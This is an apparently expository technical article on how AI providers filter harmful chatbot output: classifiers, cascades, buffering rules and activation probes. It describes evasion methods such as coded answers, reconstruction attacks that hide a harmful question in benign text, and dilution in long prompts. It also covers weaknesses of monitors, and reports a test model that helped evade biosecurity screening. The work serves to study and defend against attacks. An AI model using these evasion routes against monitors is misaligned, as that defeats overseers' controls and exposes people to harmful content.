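The two Haiku classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, in which inputs averaged 19,323 tokens and outputs 607. They counted the tokens each model would read and write, applied Anthropic's published prices, and compared the classifiers' cost with that of the guarded model. For simplicity, they assumed that the output classifier ran on complete answers rather than a stream, and that the server did not have to reprocess the classifiers' standard instructions each time.

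Most of this added computation goes to reading prompts, which can include long documents and conversation histories. The input classifier reads 19,323 tokens for every 607 that the output classifier reads, and both are the same size. Checking the answer as it is written therefore accounts for about 3% of the tokens, or roughly 0.7 of the 23.7 percentage points. This estimate depends on the mix of traffic, and it measures computation rather than delay for the user.

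An extra 23.7% is a lot for a company that serves millions of people, especially since most of them never ask about weapons. A smaller classifier would cost less, but Sharma and colleagues found that larger ones were consistently harder to evade. Anthropic's next system had to address this trade-off and a weakness in how the two classifiers divided their work.

### Reading the answer together with the prompt

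A classifier that sees only the answer has no access to special meanings the user gave to words in the prompt. A reader of the detective novel might ask the chatbot to call the gardener "the teapot" and murder "breakfast". The reply "the teapot made breakfast" gives away the ending but looks harmless on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers used the same method against Anthropic's earlier design. Some had the model refer to chemicals as food flavourings, and others used riddles and metaphors.

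The input classifier was supposed to block prompts that set up such codes, but attackers found a way round it as well. In a reconstruction attack, they split a harmful question into pieces and hide them in a long, harmless text, such as among the functions of a computer program. No single piece looks suspicious. The model puts the question together as it starts to answer, after the input classifier has run. If the attacker also asks for a disguised answer, the output classifier may miss it too.

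An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the prompt. It first checks the prompt alone, as an input classifier would. It then keeps the prompt in memory and reads the answer in small batches of tokens as the model writes it. In a reconstruction attack, it has access to both the scattered pieces and the question that the model assembles from them. In the novel example, it has the context to interpret "teapot".

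Anthropic's researchers found that their existing input classifier also worked well on exchanges, meaning the prompt and answer together, so they used it unchanged and dropped the separate output classifier. The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the old pair. It used a Haiku-sized model to read both prompt and answer, while the version of the old system that they tested used a model smaller than Haiku to read the answers.

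In human testing, the rate of serious vulnerabilities fell by about half, from 13 in 695,000 attempts to 2 in 226,000. This drop could easily be chance, since testers would have found only about four in 226,000 attempts at the old rate. The clearer reason to prefer the exchange classifier is that it reads the answer together with the prompt, and some coded answers cannot be understood without the prompt.

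The exchange classifier gives up one advantage of an output-only design. Because it reads the prompt, an attacker can write text intended to mislead it directly. Cunningham and colleagues mention that a provider could run both kinds together, but they tested the exchange classifier alone because that was simpler.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

To reduce the compute needed, the researchers built a cascade, in which a classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more. The first classifier cannot block anything, so if it flags a harmless exchange, the provider has to run a second check but the user can still get the answer. It can therefore flag exchanges much more readily than a classifier that makes the final decision.

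Suppose the first classifier in a cascade uses little compute and flags 10% of harmless exchanges for a second classifier, which uses more compute and wrongly blocks 1% of those. Only 0.1% of harmless exchanges are then blocked. If the first classifier also flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 93.1%. Improving the second classifier cannot raise the total above 98%, because it never receives the 2% that the first one missed. Designers of a cascade therefore have to make sure above all that the first classifier misses very few harmful exchanges.

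Anthropic set its cheap classifier to flag the vast majority of attacks collected in internal testing, which sent about 10% of traffic on to the expensive classifier, based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The cheap classifier cost about a third as much to run. If the expensive classifier costs 1 unit per exchange it checks, the cheap one adds 0.33 units to every exchange and the expensive one adds 0.10 on average. The cheap classifier therefore accounts for 77% of the total cost, which matches the researchers' figure. Sending fewer exchanges to the expensive classifier would save little more, so a larger saving would have to come from making the first check cheaper.

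The complete system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but only part of that reduction came from the cascade. Cunningham and colleagues report that the updated compute-intensive classifier alone gave a threefold reduction, because it came with a newer model and more efficient software. The cascade accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8. Its rate of serious vulnerabilities was almost the same as the exchange classifier's, so the saving did not visibly weaken security.

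| System | Relative cost of the safeguard |
|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 |

In a later version, Anthropic used an activation probe for the lightweight check, which reduced relative compute use to 3.5. These figures weaken the complaint, common among supporters of refusal training, that external filters use too many resources. Compute use is a reasonable worry if a provider has to run a large classifier on all traffic, but a cascade runs that classifier on only a small share of it.

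### OpenAI's two-stage monitor

OpenAI also uses a check that takes little compute, followed by one that takes more. In 2025, it decided to treat GPT-5 Thinking as highly capable in biology and chemistry, a rating that calls for extra safeguards. The first check for that model was originally a fast classifier that determined whether content was related to biology, whereas Anthropic's equivalent classifier screens for signs of a jailbreak.

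Recognising a subject is easier than recognising harm, so a small model can do it well. A topic filter also doesn't need to infer what a user intends. However, it sends everything on the subject to the more compute-intensive monitor, including a biology student's homework, and it may miss an answer whose subject the attacker has disguised. In the novel example, a crime filter would probably not flag a teapot making breakfast. Anthropic's approach should send fewer ordinary questions for a second check, but it depends on a small model to recognise new attacks.

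OpenAI had extended the design to cybersecurity by the time it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Topic classifiers for the two areas check every conversation, some by reading the text and others by reading the model's activations. If any of them flags the content, it goes to what OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, a model trained to place answers in a detailed list of threats. The safety reasoner blocks answers in the high-risk categories. It serves the same purpose as Anthropic's more compute-intensive classifier, but it reasons about the content before deciding.

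That reasoning takes time, and the guarded model may keep writing while it happens. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI therefore pauses the stream if activation classifiers indicate that the model may be about to produce harmful content. A separate check then decides whether to block the answer or let it continue. OpenAI first used this arrangement for Sol and Terra, two of the models covered in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026). Most users of a cascade like this should notice no delay, because the stream pauses only when something looks suspicious.

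The monitor also enforces stricter rules than the model's own training. For most users, it blocks some dual-use help that the model might give, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus. Vetted researchers can get a more permissive configuration, although some blocks remain. A separate classifier makes this easy because one model can serve both groups. A model's own refusals can also vary somewhat by user, as Astra's stricter behaviour towards risky accounts shows.

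### Whether the safeguards fail together

A second safeguard helps most when it fails on different attacks from the first. Suppose that 10% of attacks get past the model's refusals and 5% get past the classifier. If the failures are independent, only 0.5% of attacks get past both. If every attack that gets past the classifier also gets past the model's refusals, 5% get past both, and the refusals add no protection beyond the classifier's.

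OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate our safeguards". Anthropic's first prototype had less separation because Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned its classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model the classifiers were guarding. The model and the classifiers may therefore have missed some of the same attacks. But the classifiers were trained differently and for a different task, and they clearly caught attacks that the model did not. On a sample of prompts from Anthropic's human testers, attack success fell from about 14% with refusal training alone to 0.5% with both classifiers.

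Tests of an OpenAI model show why a provider might want safeguards that can fail separately. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), one early variant ran without the biology classifiers and rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. GPT-6 Astra had not behaved this way in the same kind of test. All variants with the full production safeguards refused the task every time, presumably because the classifiers blocked answers that the early model would have given. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the classifiers.

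## The case for holding text back until it has been checked

A streaming classifier can detect a harmful answer but stop it too late. In the detective-novel example, the reader learned the ending before the filter cut the answer off.

Some developers would therefore hold each passage on the server until a filter has cleared it. If the passage fails, the user never receives it. A slow check then delays the answer but doesn't let unchecked text through, so the provider can use a larger classifier, or one that reasons before it decides.

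Holding text can also make the filter more accurate, because a finished passage is easier to judge than a fragment. For example, a filter that checks unfinished sentences might block "The gardener killed only weeds" at the word "killed", although the full sentence is harmless.

*SentGuard* shows how large this effect can be in its tests of Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's guard model. The model had an F1 score of 91.8% on one set of complete answers. (F1 combines the share of harmful answers that a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct.) When the researchers ran it after every sentence instead, it flagged 59% of the safe answers at some point. Part of the increase in false flags comes from having many chances to make a mistake in each answer, but a provider that checks after every sentence has the same problem.

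Buffering only prevents text from being released before the filter has checked it, though. If the filter wrongly clears a passage, the server releases it and can't take it back. Suppose an answer contains four steps that look harmless and a fifth that reveals their purpose. A server that releases one sentence at a time will already have sent the first four. If it holds the complete answer, it can still withhold all five. Supporters of buffering therefore have to decide how much text to hold.

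### Four release rules

The average answer in Anthropic's 2025 sample of Claude.ai traffic was 607 tokens long. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, a model needs 12.1 seconds to write it.

The strictest rule is to hold the whole answer. The model writes all 607 tokens, the filter checks them once, and the server sends everything or nothing. The user sees nothing for 12.1 seconds plus the time for one check.

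Under a fixed-chunk rule, the server collects a set number of tokens, has the filter check them, and releases them together. Meanwhile, the model writes the next chunk. With chunks of 128 tokens, the first text appears after 2.6 seconds plus the time the check takes.

A server can also release text one sentence at a time, sending each sentence to the filter when it detects the closing punctuation. If a typical sentence has 25 tokens, the user waits half a second plus the time for the check. The filter always checks whole sentences, but it runs about 25 times per answer.

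The last option is to show the text immediately and check it in parallel. The server sends each token to the user as the model produces it, gives the filter a copy, and stops the stream if the filter finds a violation. This adds no delay, but the user receives everything the model writes before the stream is stopped.

| Release rule | Wait for the first text, before checking time | Checks per answer |
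|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 12.1 seconds | 1 |
| Chunks of 128 tokens | 2.6 seconds | 5 |
| Sentences of 25 tokens | 0.5 seconds | 25 |
| Show at once, check behind | None | Depends on the interval |

Almost all of this delay comes from waiting for the model to write enough text to check. Microsoft estimates that its cloud filters take only about 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where they check text.

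For someone reading on a screen, most of that delay comes at the start. A chunk of 128 tokens is about 75 words, which takes 19 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. The next chunk is ready less than three seconds after the first, so the reader doesn't have to wait again. The answer finishes about when it would have without a filter, plus the time for one last check. A faster model, generating 150 tokens a second, produces the first chunk in 0.9 seconds and the whole answer in four.

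### Harmful passages that cross a boundary

A fixed-chunk rule cuts the text after a set length, even in the middle of a sentence. In the novel example, one chunk might end with "The person who killed the colonel was" and the next begin with "the gardener, who had borrowed the rake". Neither chunk reveals the ending by itself, so a filter that reads them separately would clear both.

The usual remedy is to overlap the passages that the filter reads. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* describes how NeMo Guardrails, the company's toolkit for filtering model output, does this. By default, the first check covers tokens 1 to 200 and the second covers tokens 151 to 400, of which only tokens 201 to 400 are new to the user. The 50 repeated tokens let the filter read the sentence about the colonel from its beginning and block the chunk that names the gardener.

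The first half of the sentence has already been sent to the user. That does no harm here, because it is useless without the second half, but it would matter if the break between the two halves fell in the middle of a password or a home address.

*Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule. Its system protects a company's private documents from users who try to make a chatbot copy them out. It plants random marker strings in the documents, so a marker in the answer indicates that the model is copying. The server releases each buffer of text only after checking it together with the next one, so that if a marker is split across the two, neither half reaches the user. Users wait longer because the server needs two buffers before it can release one. With 128-token buffers, the first text would appear after 5.1 seconds.

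This works for markers because the developer knows how long they are and can make each buffer at least that long, but harmful prose has no maximum length. If an answer lists ingredients in its first chunk and quantities in its fourth, an overlap of 50 tokens will not put both in the same check. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need more context and warns that checks on 128-token chunks, though faster, may miss violations that cross a boundary.

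If a filter rereads the answer from the beginning at every check, it can judge each new chunk in the context of everything before it, but it still can't take back the chunks already sent.

### Releasing one sentence at a time

SentGuard, which researchers at Fudan University and Shanghai AI Laboratory published in June 2026, holds back each chunk of an answer until a guard model has cleared it. The server groups tokens into chunks at punctuation marks. When a chunk is complete, the guard model reads the user's question and the whole answer so far, while the chatbot writes the next chunk.

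The SentGuard team trained the guard on StreamSafe, a collection of 62,000 complete and partial conversations, each labelled safe, uncertain or unsafe based on the text up to that point. Anthropic instead trained its output classifier on partial answers that all carried the label of the finished answer. For harmful answers, the SentGuard team took more samples from around the first unsafe sentence to teach the guard to recognise where an answer turns harmful.

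On WildGuardTest, a public benchmark, a guard trained only on complete conversations caught 54% of unsafe answers by the end of the first sentence. Adding partial conversations to the training data raised this to 83%. Guards built on models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters performed almost identically on StreamSafe's test set. Anthropic had found that larger classifiers were harder to evade, but it was testing them against determined attackers, which the SentGuard team did not do.

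On average across five benchmarks, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard model that scores every token, caught 69.6% and wrongly flagged 9.3%. Some of that gap arises because one of the benchmarks is SentGuard's own, StreamSafe, which favors it. On the other four, SentGuard caught 90.7% within two sentences and Qwen3Guard-Stream caught 77.8%, and they wrongly flagged 8.1% and 8.5% of safe answers, respectively.

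SentGuard catches harmful answers earlier, but outside its own benchmark it wrongly blocks about as many safe answers as a filter that works token by token. This supports the idea that whole sentences are easier to judge less strongly than one might expect. The two guards also differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of waiting for the end of a sentence. Wrongly blocking one safe answer in 13 would be intolerable in an ordinary chatbot, although benchmarks like these contain far more sensitive questions than ordinary traffic does.

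SentGuard averaged an F1 score of 88.7% on complete answers, compared with 88.5% for the best of the other guards. Learning to judge partial text had therefore not made it worse at judging complete answers.

The researchers estimated the delay by replaying test answers at different speeds. An average answer had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds. If the chatbot stopped writing during every check, the answer would finish 576 milliseconds late. If it wrote the next chunk during each check, the answer would finish only 36 milliseconds late at speeds up to 160 tokens a second, because only the last check would add delay. At 320 tokens a second, the chatbot wrote chunks faster than the guard could check them, and the delay grew to 102.5 milliseconds.

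These figures measure how much later the answer ends. They leave out the wait for the first chunk and its check, which would be about a quarter of a second at 50 tokens a second. That is still short enough for most chat products, if a live server under heavy load can match the simulation.

Checking an answer sentence by sentence also saves some computation. SentGuard classified unsafe answers after processing an average of 5% to 27% of their tokens, depending on the benchmark, so the chatbot did not have to generate the rest. A server that checks only complete answers has to generate all of an unsafe answer before discarding it.

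### What cloud providers hold by default

Many businesses use the filter that comes with their cloud service, so its default setting determines whether their users see unchecked text. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, the Azure OpenAI service by default buffers text and releases it in chunks after checking it. Amazon's Bedrock does the same, and Amazon describes this mode as more accurate than checking in the background. Both companies let developers choose to show text immediately instead.

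With streaming off, the NeMo Guardrails toolkit holds the whole answer until the checks are complete. With streaming on, it sends each chunk to the user before checking it by default, but developers can change this with the "stream_first" setting.

| Service | Default for streamed answers | Alternative | Warning about unchecked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | Checks buffered chunks, then shows them | Shows tokens at once and checks behind | Users could see harmful text; developers should be ready to redact it |
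| AWS Bedrock | Scans one or more chunks, then shows them | Shows chunks at once and scans behind | Chunks may contain inappropriate content until the scan finishes |
| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails | Shows chunks of 200 tokens, then checks them | Checks each chunk, then shows it | Users have already received the text when a check blocks it |

NVIDIA's example configuration for maximum safety holds back chunks of 300 tokens, which would take six seconds to fill at 50 tokens a second. Its low-latency example uses chunks of 50 tokens and shows them before the check. If a check fails in that mode, the toolkit sends an error message and ends the stream. NVIDIA leaves the developer's own program to deal with the text already sent.

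Microsoft is the only one of the three to limit how late its filter can flag a violation. In asynchronous mode, it guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the violation, or roughly 170 words. In an example from its documentation, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The filter for copyrighted material stops the stream, but only after the service has sent the passage it flags, which runs from character 65 to character 1,056. For song lyrics, the consequence is mainly legal. Microsoft warns that its promise to defend customers against copyright claims might not cover material that it flags late.

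When *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service* (Zarfati, 2023) introduced this mode, Microsoft offered it only to customers with approved applications, because some harmful text might get through. The same restriction applied in October 2024, while the mode was still in preview. Microsoft now offers it to all customers.

Even in the default mode, Azure completes a request without filtering if the filter is down or can't finish in time, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The developer can detect this by checking the results for an error message. Holding text back protects users only if the server keeps holding it when the check doesn't run or finish, and a provider that does this has to accept that a broken filter will take the chatbot offline.

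### Deleting an answer after the user has read it

A product that shows text before checking it can still remove it later, and Microsoft recommends that developers using its asynchronous mode build this feature. Removing text afterwards is the weakest way to withhold an answer, as users of DeepSeek's chatbot found in January 2025.

That month DeepSeek's app became popular around the world, and users soon noticed that it deleted its own answers. For RFA's *How does DeepSeek answer sensitive questions about China?* (2025), reporters asked in Chinese whether Taiwan was part of China. An answer appeared briefly, then a message suggesting a change of topic replaced it. In a test for City AM's *DeepSeek's fine, just don't ask it about Taiwan*, the app deleted a fairly balanced answer about free speech in China, but the reporters had already read enough to describe what it said. Futurism's *I'm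 Sorry Dave* describes a user's screen recording, which captured another answer before it disappeared.

These answers broke political rules, and many people would say they should never have been blocked. But the same technical problem would arise if a chatbot deleted instructions for making a weapon after showing them, and a user who wanted the instructions would have more reason to record the screen.

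Deletion can also remove a lot of text that broke no rule. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test in which DeepSeek's chatbot was listing Chinese Nobel laureates and had named several scientists. When it began to write "Liu", for the dissident Liu Xiaobo, the entire list vanished. A filter that checked each line before showing it could have left out only his name.

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) studied the problem more systematically in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. In March 2025 they put 80 sensitive questions to five Chinese chatbots, including DeepSeek's, in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. They repeated each test five times and intercepted the traffic between the browser and the server. Blocks applied to a question before the model answered were very consistent. Blocks on the output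 were much less consistent, and some came so late that nearly the whole answer had already reached the user's computer.

A buffer in the browser or the app is no substitute for one on the server, because anyone who can inspect the traffic can read text that the screen never displays. Deleting text after it appears may still help a user who reads slowly or would rather not see the material, but it does little to stop someone who is trying to obtain it.

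### Where the delay matters

The main objection to buffering is that people dislike slow products, and developers do complain about the delay. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a popular programming toolkit, describes Azure's streamed text as slow and arriving "in big chunks". The fix it gives, which came from users, is to switch the filter to asynchronous mode. If developers turn off a safe default to make their product feel faster, the default no longer protects the people using that product.

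The page also points to a function that smooths the stream, which is a better remedy for the bursts. The server can release a checked chunk all at once, and the app can print it at a steady pace. This leaves only the initial wait, which depends on the size of the first chunk. A server could make that chunk a single sentence and use longer chunks afterwards, when the user already has something to read. A reasoning model may work for many seconds before it starts to answer, so another half-second would be hard to notice.

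Voice assistants are more sensitive to delay, because people expect a quick reply. Waiting 2.6 seconds for a 128-token chunk would be awkward, and waiting 12 seconds would make the product unusable. Releasing by sentence delays the start of speech by about half a second. There is no further delay after that, because a 25-token sentence takes about six seconds to say aloud, and the server can check several more in that time. Voice products also have a strong reason to hold text, since an app can't delete a sentence it has spoken. However, some models produce sound directly instead of writing text first. The SentGuard paper notes that harmful speech may have no clear sentence boundaries and leaves that case for future work.

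For coding, the case for holding text back depends on whether a person is watching the output. A programmer who watches code appear can interrupt the model as soon as it makes a mistake, and holding a 3,000-token file until it was complete would leave the programmer with nothing to read for a minute. Microsoft lists internal development tools among the uses that suit its asynchronous mode. But a coding agent that runs commands by itself can't run half a command, so the server can hold each one until it is complete and add only the time for the check. The server should do so, because if a command is removed only after it has been sent, the agent may already have run it and deleted files.

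In batch jobs, nobody is waiting for the first word. If a publisher has a model summarise 10,000 letters from readers overnight, holding each summary until it has been checked adds only the checking time. At a tenth of a second each, that is about 17 minutes, even if the filter handles them one at a time. For requests that do not stream, Azure normally returns no text when its filter blocks the answer, although in rare cases it returns part of a long one.

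Ordinary chat falls between these cases. Microsoft recommends holding text for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and suggests the faster mode for creative writing assistants. A provider can also vary the rule within one product, for example by holding text only when the question concerns chemistry or medicine. OpenAI's method pauses the stream only on suspicion, so most users don't have to wait, but it again depends on the warning arriving in time.

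## The case for reading the model's internal activations

A provider that pauses a stream only when something looks suspicious needs an early warning. Supporters of activation probes propose getting it from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it chooses each token. A probe is a middle option between refusal training and a separate text classifier. Developers can retrain it or move its threshold without changing how the model writes, and it doesn't have to process the conversation again because it reads activations the model has already computed.

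Those activations may also contain information that isn't apparent in the text. For example, if the novel's chatbot writes "the teapot made breakfast" as a coded spoiler, it has to represent which character "the teapot" stands for, and a probe might detect that. Anthropic argues that attackers can manipulate a model's output much more easily than its internal representations.

### Reusing the model's work

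A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. A provider can therefore run a probe on every token of every answer with little extra computation.

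A probe also saves time. A separate classifier can't process a token until the model has produced it, and then needs at least one pass of its own. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025) that a probe can compute its score while the model is still generating.

That earlier Anthropic study tested several ways of reusing a model's computation to detect prompts about biological weapons. A probe that used a moving average of its scores performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the guarded model, and in an illustrative calculation it required 0.1% of the model's computation. The researchers also retrained only the model's last layer as a classifier, so the classifier shares the rest of the model's computation. This performed about as well as a separate classifier a quarter of the model's size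 and required roughly 4% of the model's computation. A provider that can spare more computation than a probe needs could therefore retrain the last layer and still use much less than a large separate classifier would.

### From activations to a score

The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* reads every layer of the model. At token t, the server joins the activations from all layers into one long list, ψₜ. The probe has a list of weights of the same length, w, and a constant, b:

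zₜ = w · ψₜ + b

The dot means multiplying each activation by its own weight and adding up the products. A standard function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts the score z into a probability. A score of 0 becomes 50%, a score of 3 becomes 95%, and a score of −3 becomes 5%. Training adjusts only w and b and leaves the guarded model unchanged.

A single token can get a high score by accident, so during training the probe averages its scores over the latest 16 tokens:

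z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose the word "killed" scores 6 in a harmless passage whose other tokens all score −3. The word's score alone would give a probability of harm above 99%, but the average score of −2.4 gives 8%.

Averaging also delays detection. If an answer turns harmful and each token's score jumps from −3 to 3, the 16-token average reaches zero only after eight harmful tokens. Researchers tried different window sizes and found that about 16 tokens worked best, while much shorter or longer windows let more attacks through.

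In use, Anthropic replaces this average with an exponential moving average, which mixes the newest score with the previous average. The server then stores one number per conversation instead of the last 16 scores. If the newest score counts for half, as it did in the 2025 probes, the average reaches zero at the first harmful token and rises above zero at the second. However, the stray 6 at "killed" would raise the average to 1.5, or 82%. Choosing how much to smooth therefore involves the same trade-off between stopping harmful answers late and stopping harmless ones.

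### Two answers with the same opening

As with Anthropic's output classifier, every part of a training example carries the label of the whole. Suppose two answers from the novel's chatbot both open with the same description of the gardener's shed, but one goes on to discuss pruning and the other reveals the murder. Ordinary training would teach the probe to give the shared opening a 50% probability of being harmful, although it is harmless in both answers.

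That is a reasonable forecast of how the answer will end, but a poor basis for stopping it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues wanted the probe to score the opening as harmless and change its verdict when the text changes. They therefore weight the penalty at each position by how harmful the probe currently rates it:

L = Σ aₜ · BCE(y, pₜ), where aₜ = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ e^(z̄ₛ/τ)

BCE is the same penalty for poor estimates that Anthropic used to train its output classifier, y is the label of the whole exchange, and pₜ is the probability corresponding to z̄ₜ. The weights aₜ add up to 1, and the constant τ controls how much more weight the highest scores get. The researchers set τ to 1. In longer texts, they leave out the first 15 positions, where a full average is not yet available.

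Suppose each answer has four scored positions, and the shared opening covers the first three. At the fourth, the probe correctly scores the answer that reveals the murder at 95% and the one about pruning at 5%. The table compares the penalties for scoring the opening at 5% and at 50%.

| Probability given to the opening | Ordinary: harmful answer | Ordinary: harmless answer | Ordinary: mean | Weighted: harmful answer | Weighted: harmless answer | Weighted: mean |
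|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.30 | 0.05 | 1.17 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.41 |

Under ordinary training, 50% is better because it gives a loss of 0.53, compared with 1.17 for 5%. Under the weighted loss, 5% is clearly better. In the harmful answer, the three opening positions score −3 and the last scores 3, so the opening receives only 0.7% of the total weight, and treating it as harmless adds almost nothing to the loss.

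But it can't avoid penalties by scoring everything as harmless. If all four positions of the harmful answer scored −3, each would get equal weight and the loss would be 3.05.

The weighting also penalizes false alarms. Suppose the probe gives 95% to one position in the harmless answer and 5% to each of the other three. The ordinary loss is 0.80, because the three good estimates offset the bad one. The weighted loss is 3.03, which better reflects the effect on a stream, where one false alarm cuts off everything that follows. The 2025 output classifier dealt with this by training on the highest score so far. Anthropic also tried that method on the probe, with and without the gradual transition, but the new loss worked better.

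### Results on stored jailbreaks

To test the probe, the researchers fitted it to Claude Sonnet 4 and ran it on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these testers had contributed to the training data. The researchers set each detector's threshold to refuse 0.1% of exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

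When the probe read activations from all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. It beat the smaller of Anthropic's two text classifiers and almost matched the larger one, which the company had built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Using fewer layers consistently let more attacks through. The 16-token averaging and the weighted loss each helped alone, and using both worked best. The test used stored attacks, so no attacker could adapt them to the probe. It also counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even if the model had already written some harmful text.

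The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifier did, which is a drawback for a filter meant to allow chemistry homework. This may be because probes partly detect whether a request sounds dangerous. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that probes on several open models flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts written to sound harmful. Those probes were trained on only 450 prompts, so the percentages are a poor guide to the error rate of Anthropic's probe, but it may have a similar weakness.

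### Combining a probe with a text classifier

Combining a probe with a text classifier can help if the two make different mistakes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested for this with Spearman rank correlation, which measures how similarly two detectors rank the same exchanges from least to most suspicious and equals 1 if the rankings are identical. The correlation was lower between the probe and the Haiku-based classifier than between the two text classifiers, even though all three were trained on similar data.

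The researchers then took a weighted average of the two scores in each pair. The probe and the Haiku-based classifier together let through fewer attacks than either did alone, and fewer than the pair of text classifiers, which takes more compute to run. The researchers chose the weights that worked best on the test data, which makes the results look slightly better than they should, but the probe and the Haiku-based classifier did nearly as well with equal weights.

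In Anthropic's production cascade, the first stage's score therefore also counts towards the final decision. The probe monitors every exchange as the model writes. If its score passes a threshold, the Haiku-based classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines both scores:

final score = 0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · classifier score

Suppose the system blocks an answer when the final score is above 0, the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3. The final score is (0.55 × 2) + (0.45 × −3) = −0.25, so the answer continues. If the probe gave 4 instead, the final score would be 0.85 and the system would block the answer, because the probe's score would outweigh the classifier's.

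Anthropic ran this system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 2025, using a probe fitted to that model. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second check, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, so the second check cleared roughly 99% of the escalated exchanges.

### Where the 1% comes from

The compute figures for Anthropic's systems are relative to its earlier pair of input and output classifiers, which is set at 100. The first such pair added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. If 100 units correspond to that 23.7%, the figures convert as follows.

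| System | Relative compute | Approximate addition to the model's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 23.7% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 35.6% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 6.6% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 0.8% |

This is close to the roughly 1% that Anthropic gives for the new system on Claude Opus 4 traffic. The match is only approximate because the 23.7% came from an older model and a somewhat different pair of classifiers.

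Two changes explain the fall from 27.8 to 3.5 almost exactly. In the cascade of text classifiers, the first stage accounted for 77% of the cost, or 21.4 units, which the probe reduces to almost nothing. The other 6.4 units came from running the larger classifier on about 10% of traffic, and running it on 5.5% costs 3.5 units. The larger classifier now accounts for nearly all the cost, so further savings would have to come from escalating fewer exchanges to it or replacing it with a cheaper one.

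Anthropic has since used the same arrangement against cyberattacks. According to NeuralTrust, a security company, a probe screens all traffic to Claude Opus 5 and escalates suspicious conversations to a trained language-model classifier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes the model's cyber safeguards as the same as Claude Fable 5's except for one change to the rules, so Fable 5 presumably has a probe too. OpenAI also uses classifiers that read activations to select conversations for its safety reasoner and to pause risky streams.

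### Google's probes and very long prompts

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed published account of how probes fail. The researchers trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. The experiments covered only prompts, so they show how well probes recognise a harmful request but not whether a probe can stop an answer partway through.

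The main difficulty was prompt length. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, so an attacker can put a short harmful request beside a lot of ordinary code. The simplest probe averages its scores over all the tokens in the prompt. If 200 harmful tokens score 5 and the other 899,800 score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. An attention probe learns to give more weight to the tokens that matter, but the small weights on so many other tokens still add up.

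The probe Google selected instead computes a weighted average within every window of 10 tokens and takes the highest result. In the example, some windows contain only harmful tokens, so the probe's score is 5 regardless of the prompt's length.

| Detector | Attacks missed in long prompts | Attacks missed in escalating conversations | Attacks missed when disguised as stories | Harmless long prompts flagged |
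|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 5.4% | 14.2% | 13.6% |
| Google's selected probe | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

Taking the highest score is not enough by itself, as the third row shows, because a long prompt gives a probe many chances to make a mistake. The linear version flagged more than one in eight harmless long prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Another solution is to train the probe on long prompts. An attention probe trained that way missed only 1.3% of attacks in long prompts, but its training cost 22 times as much.

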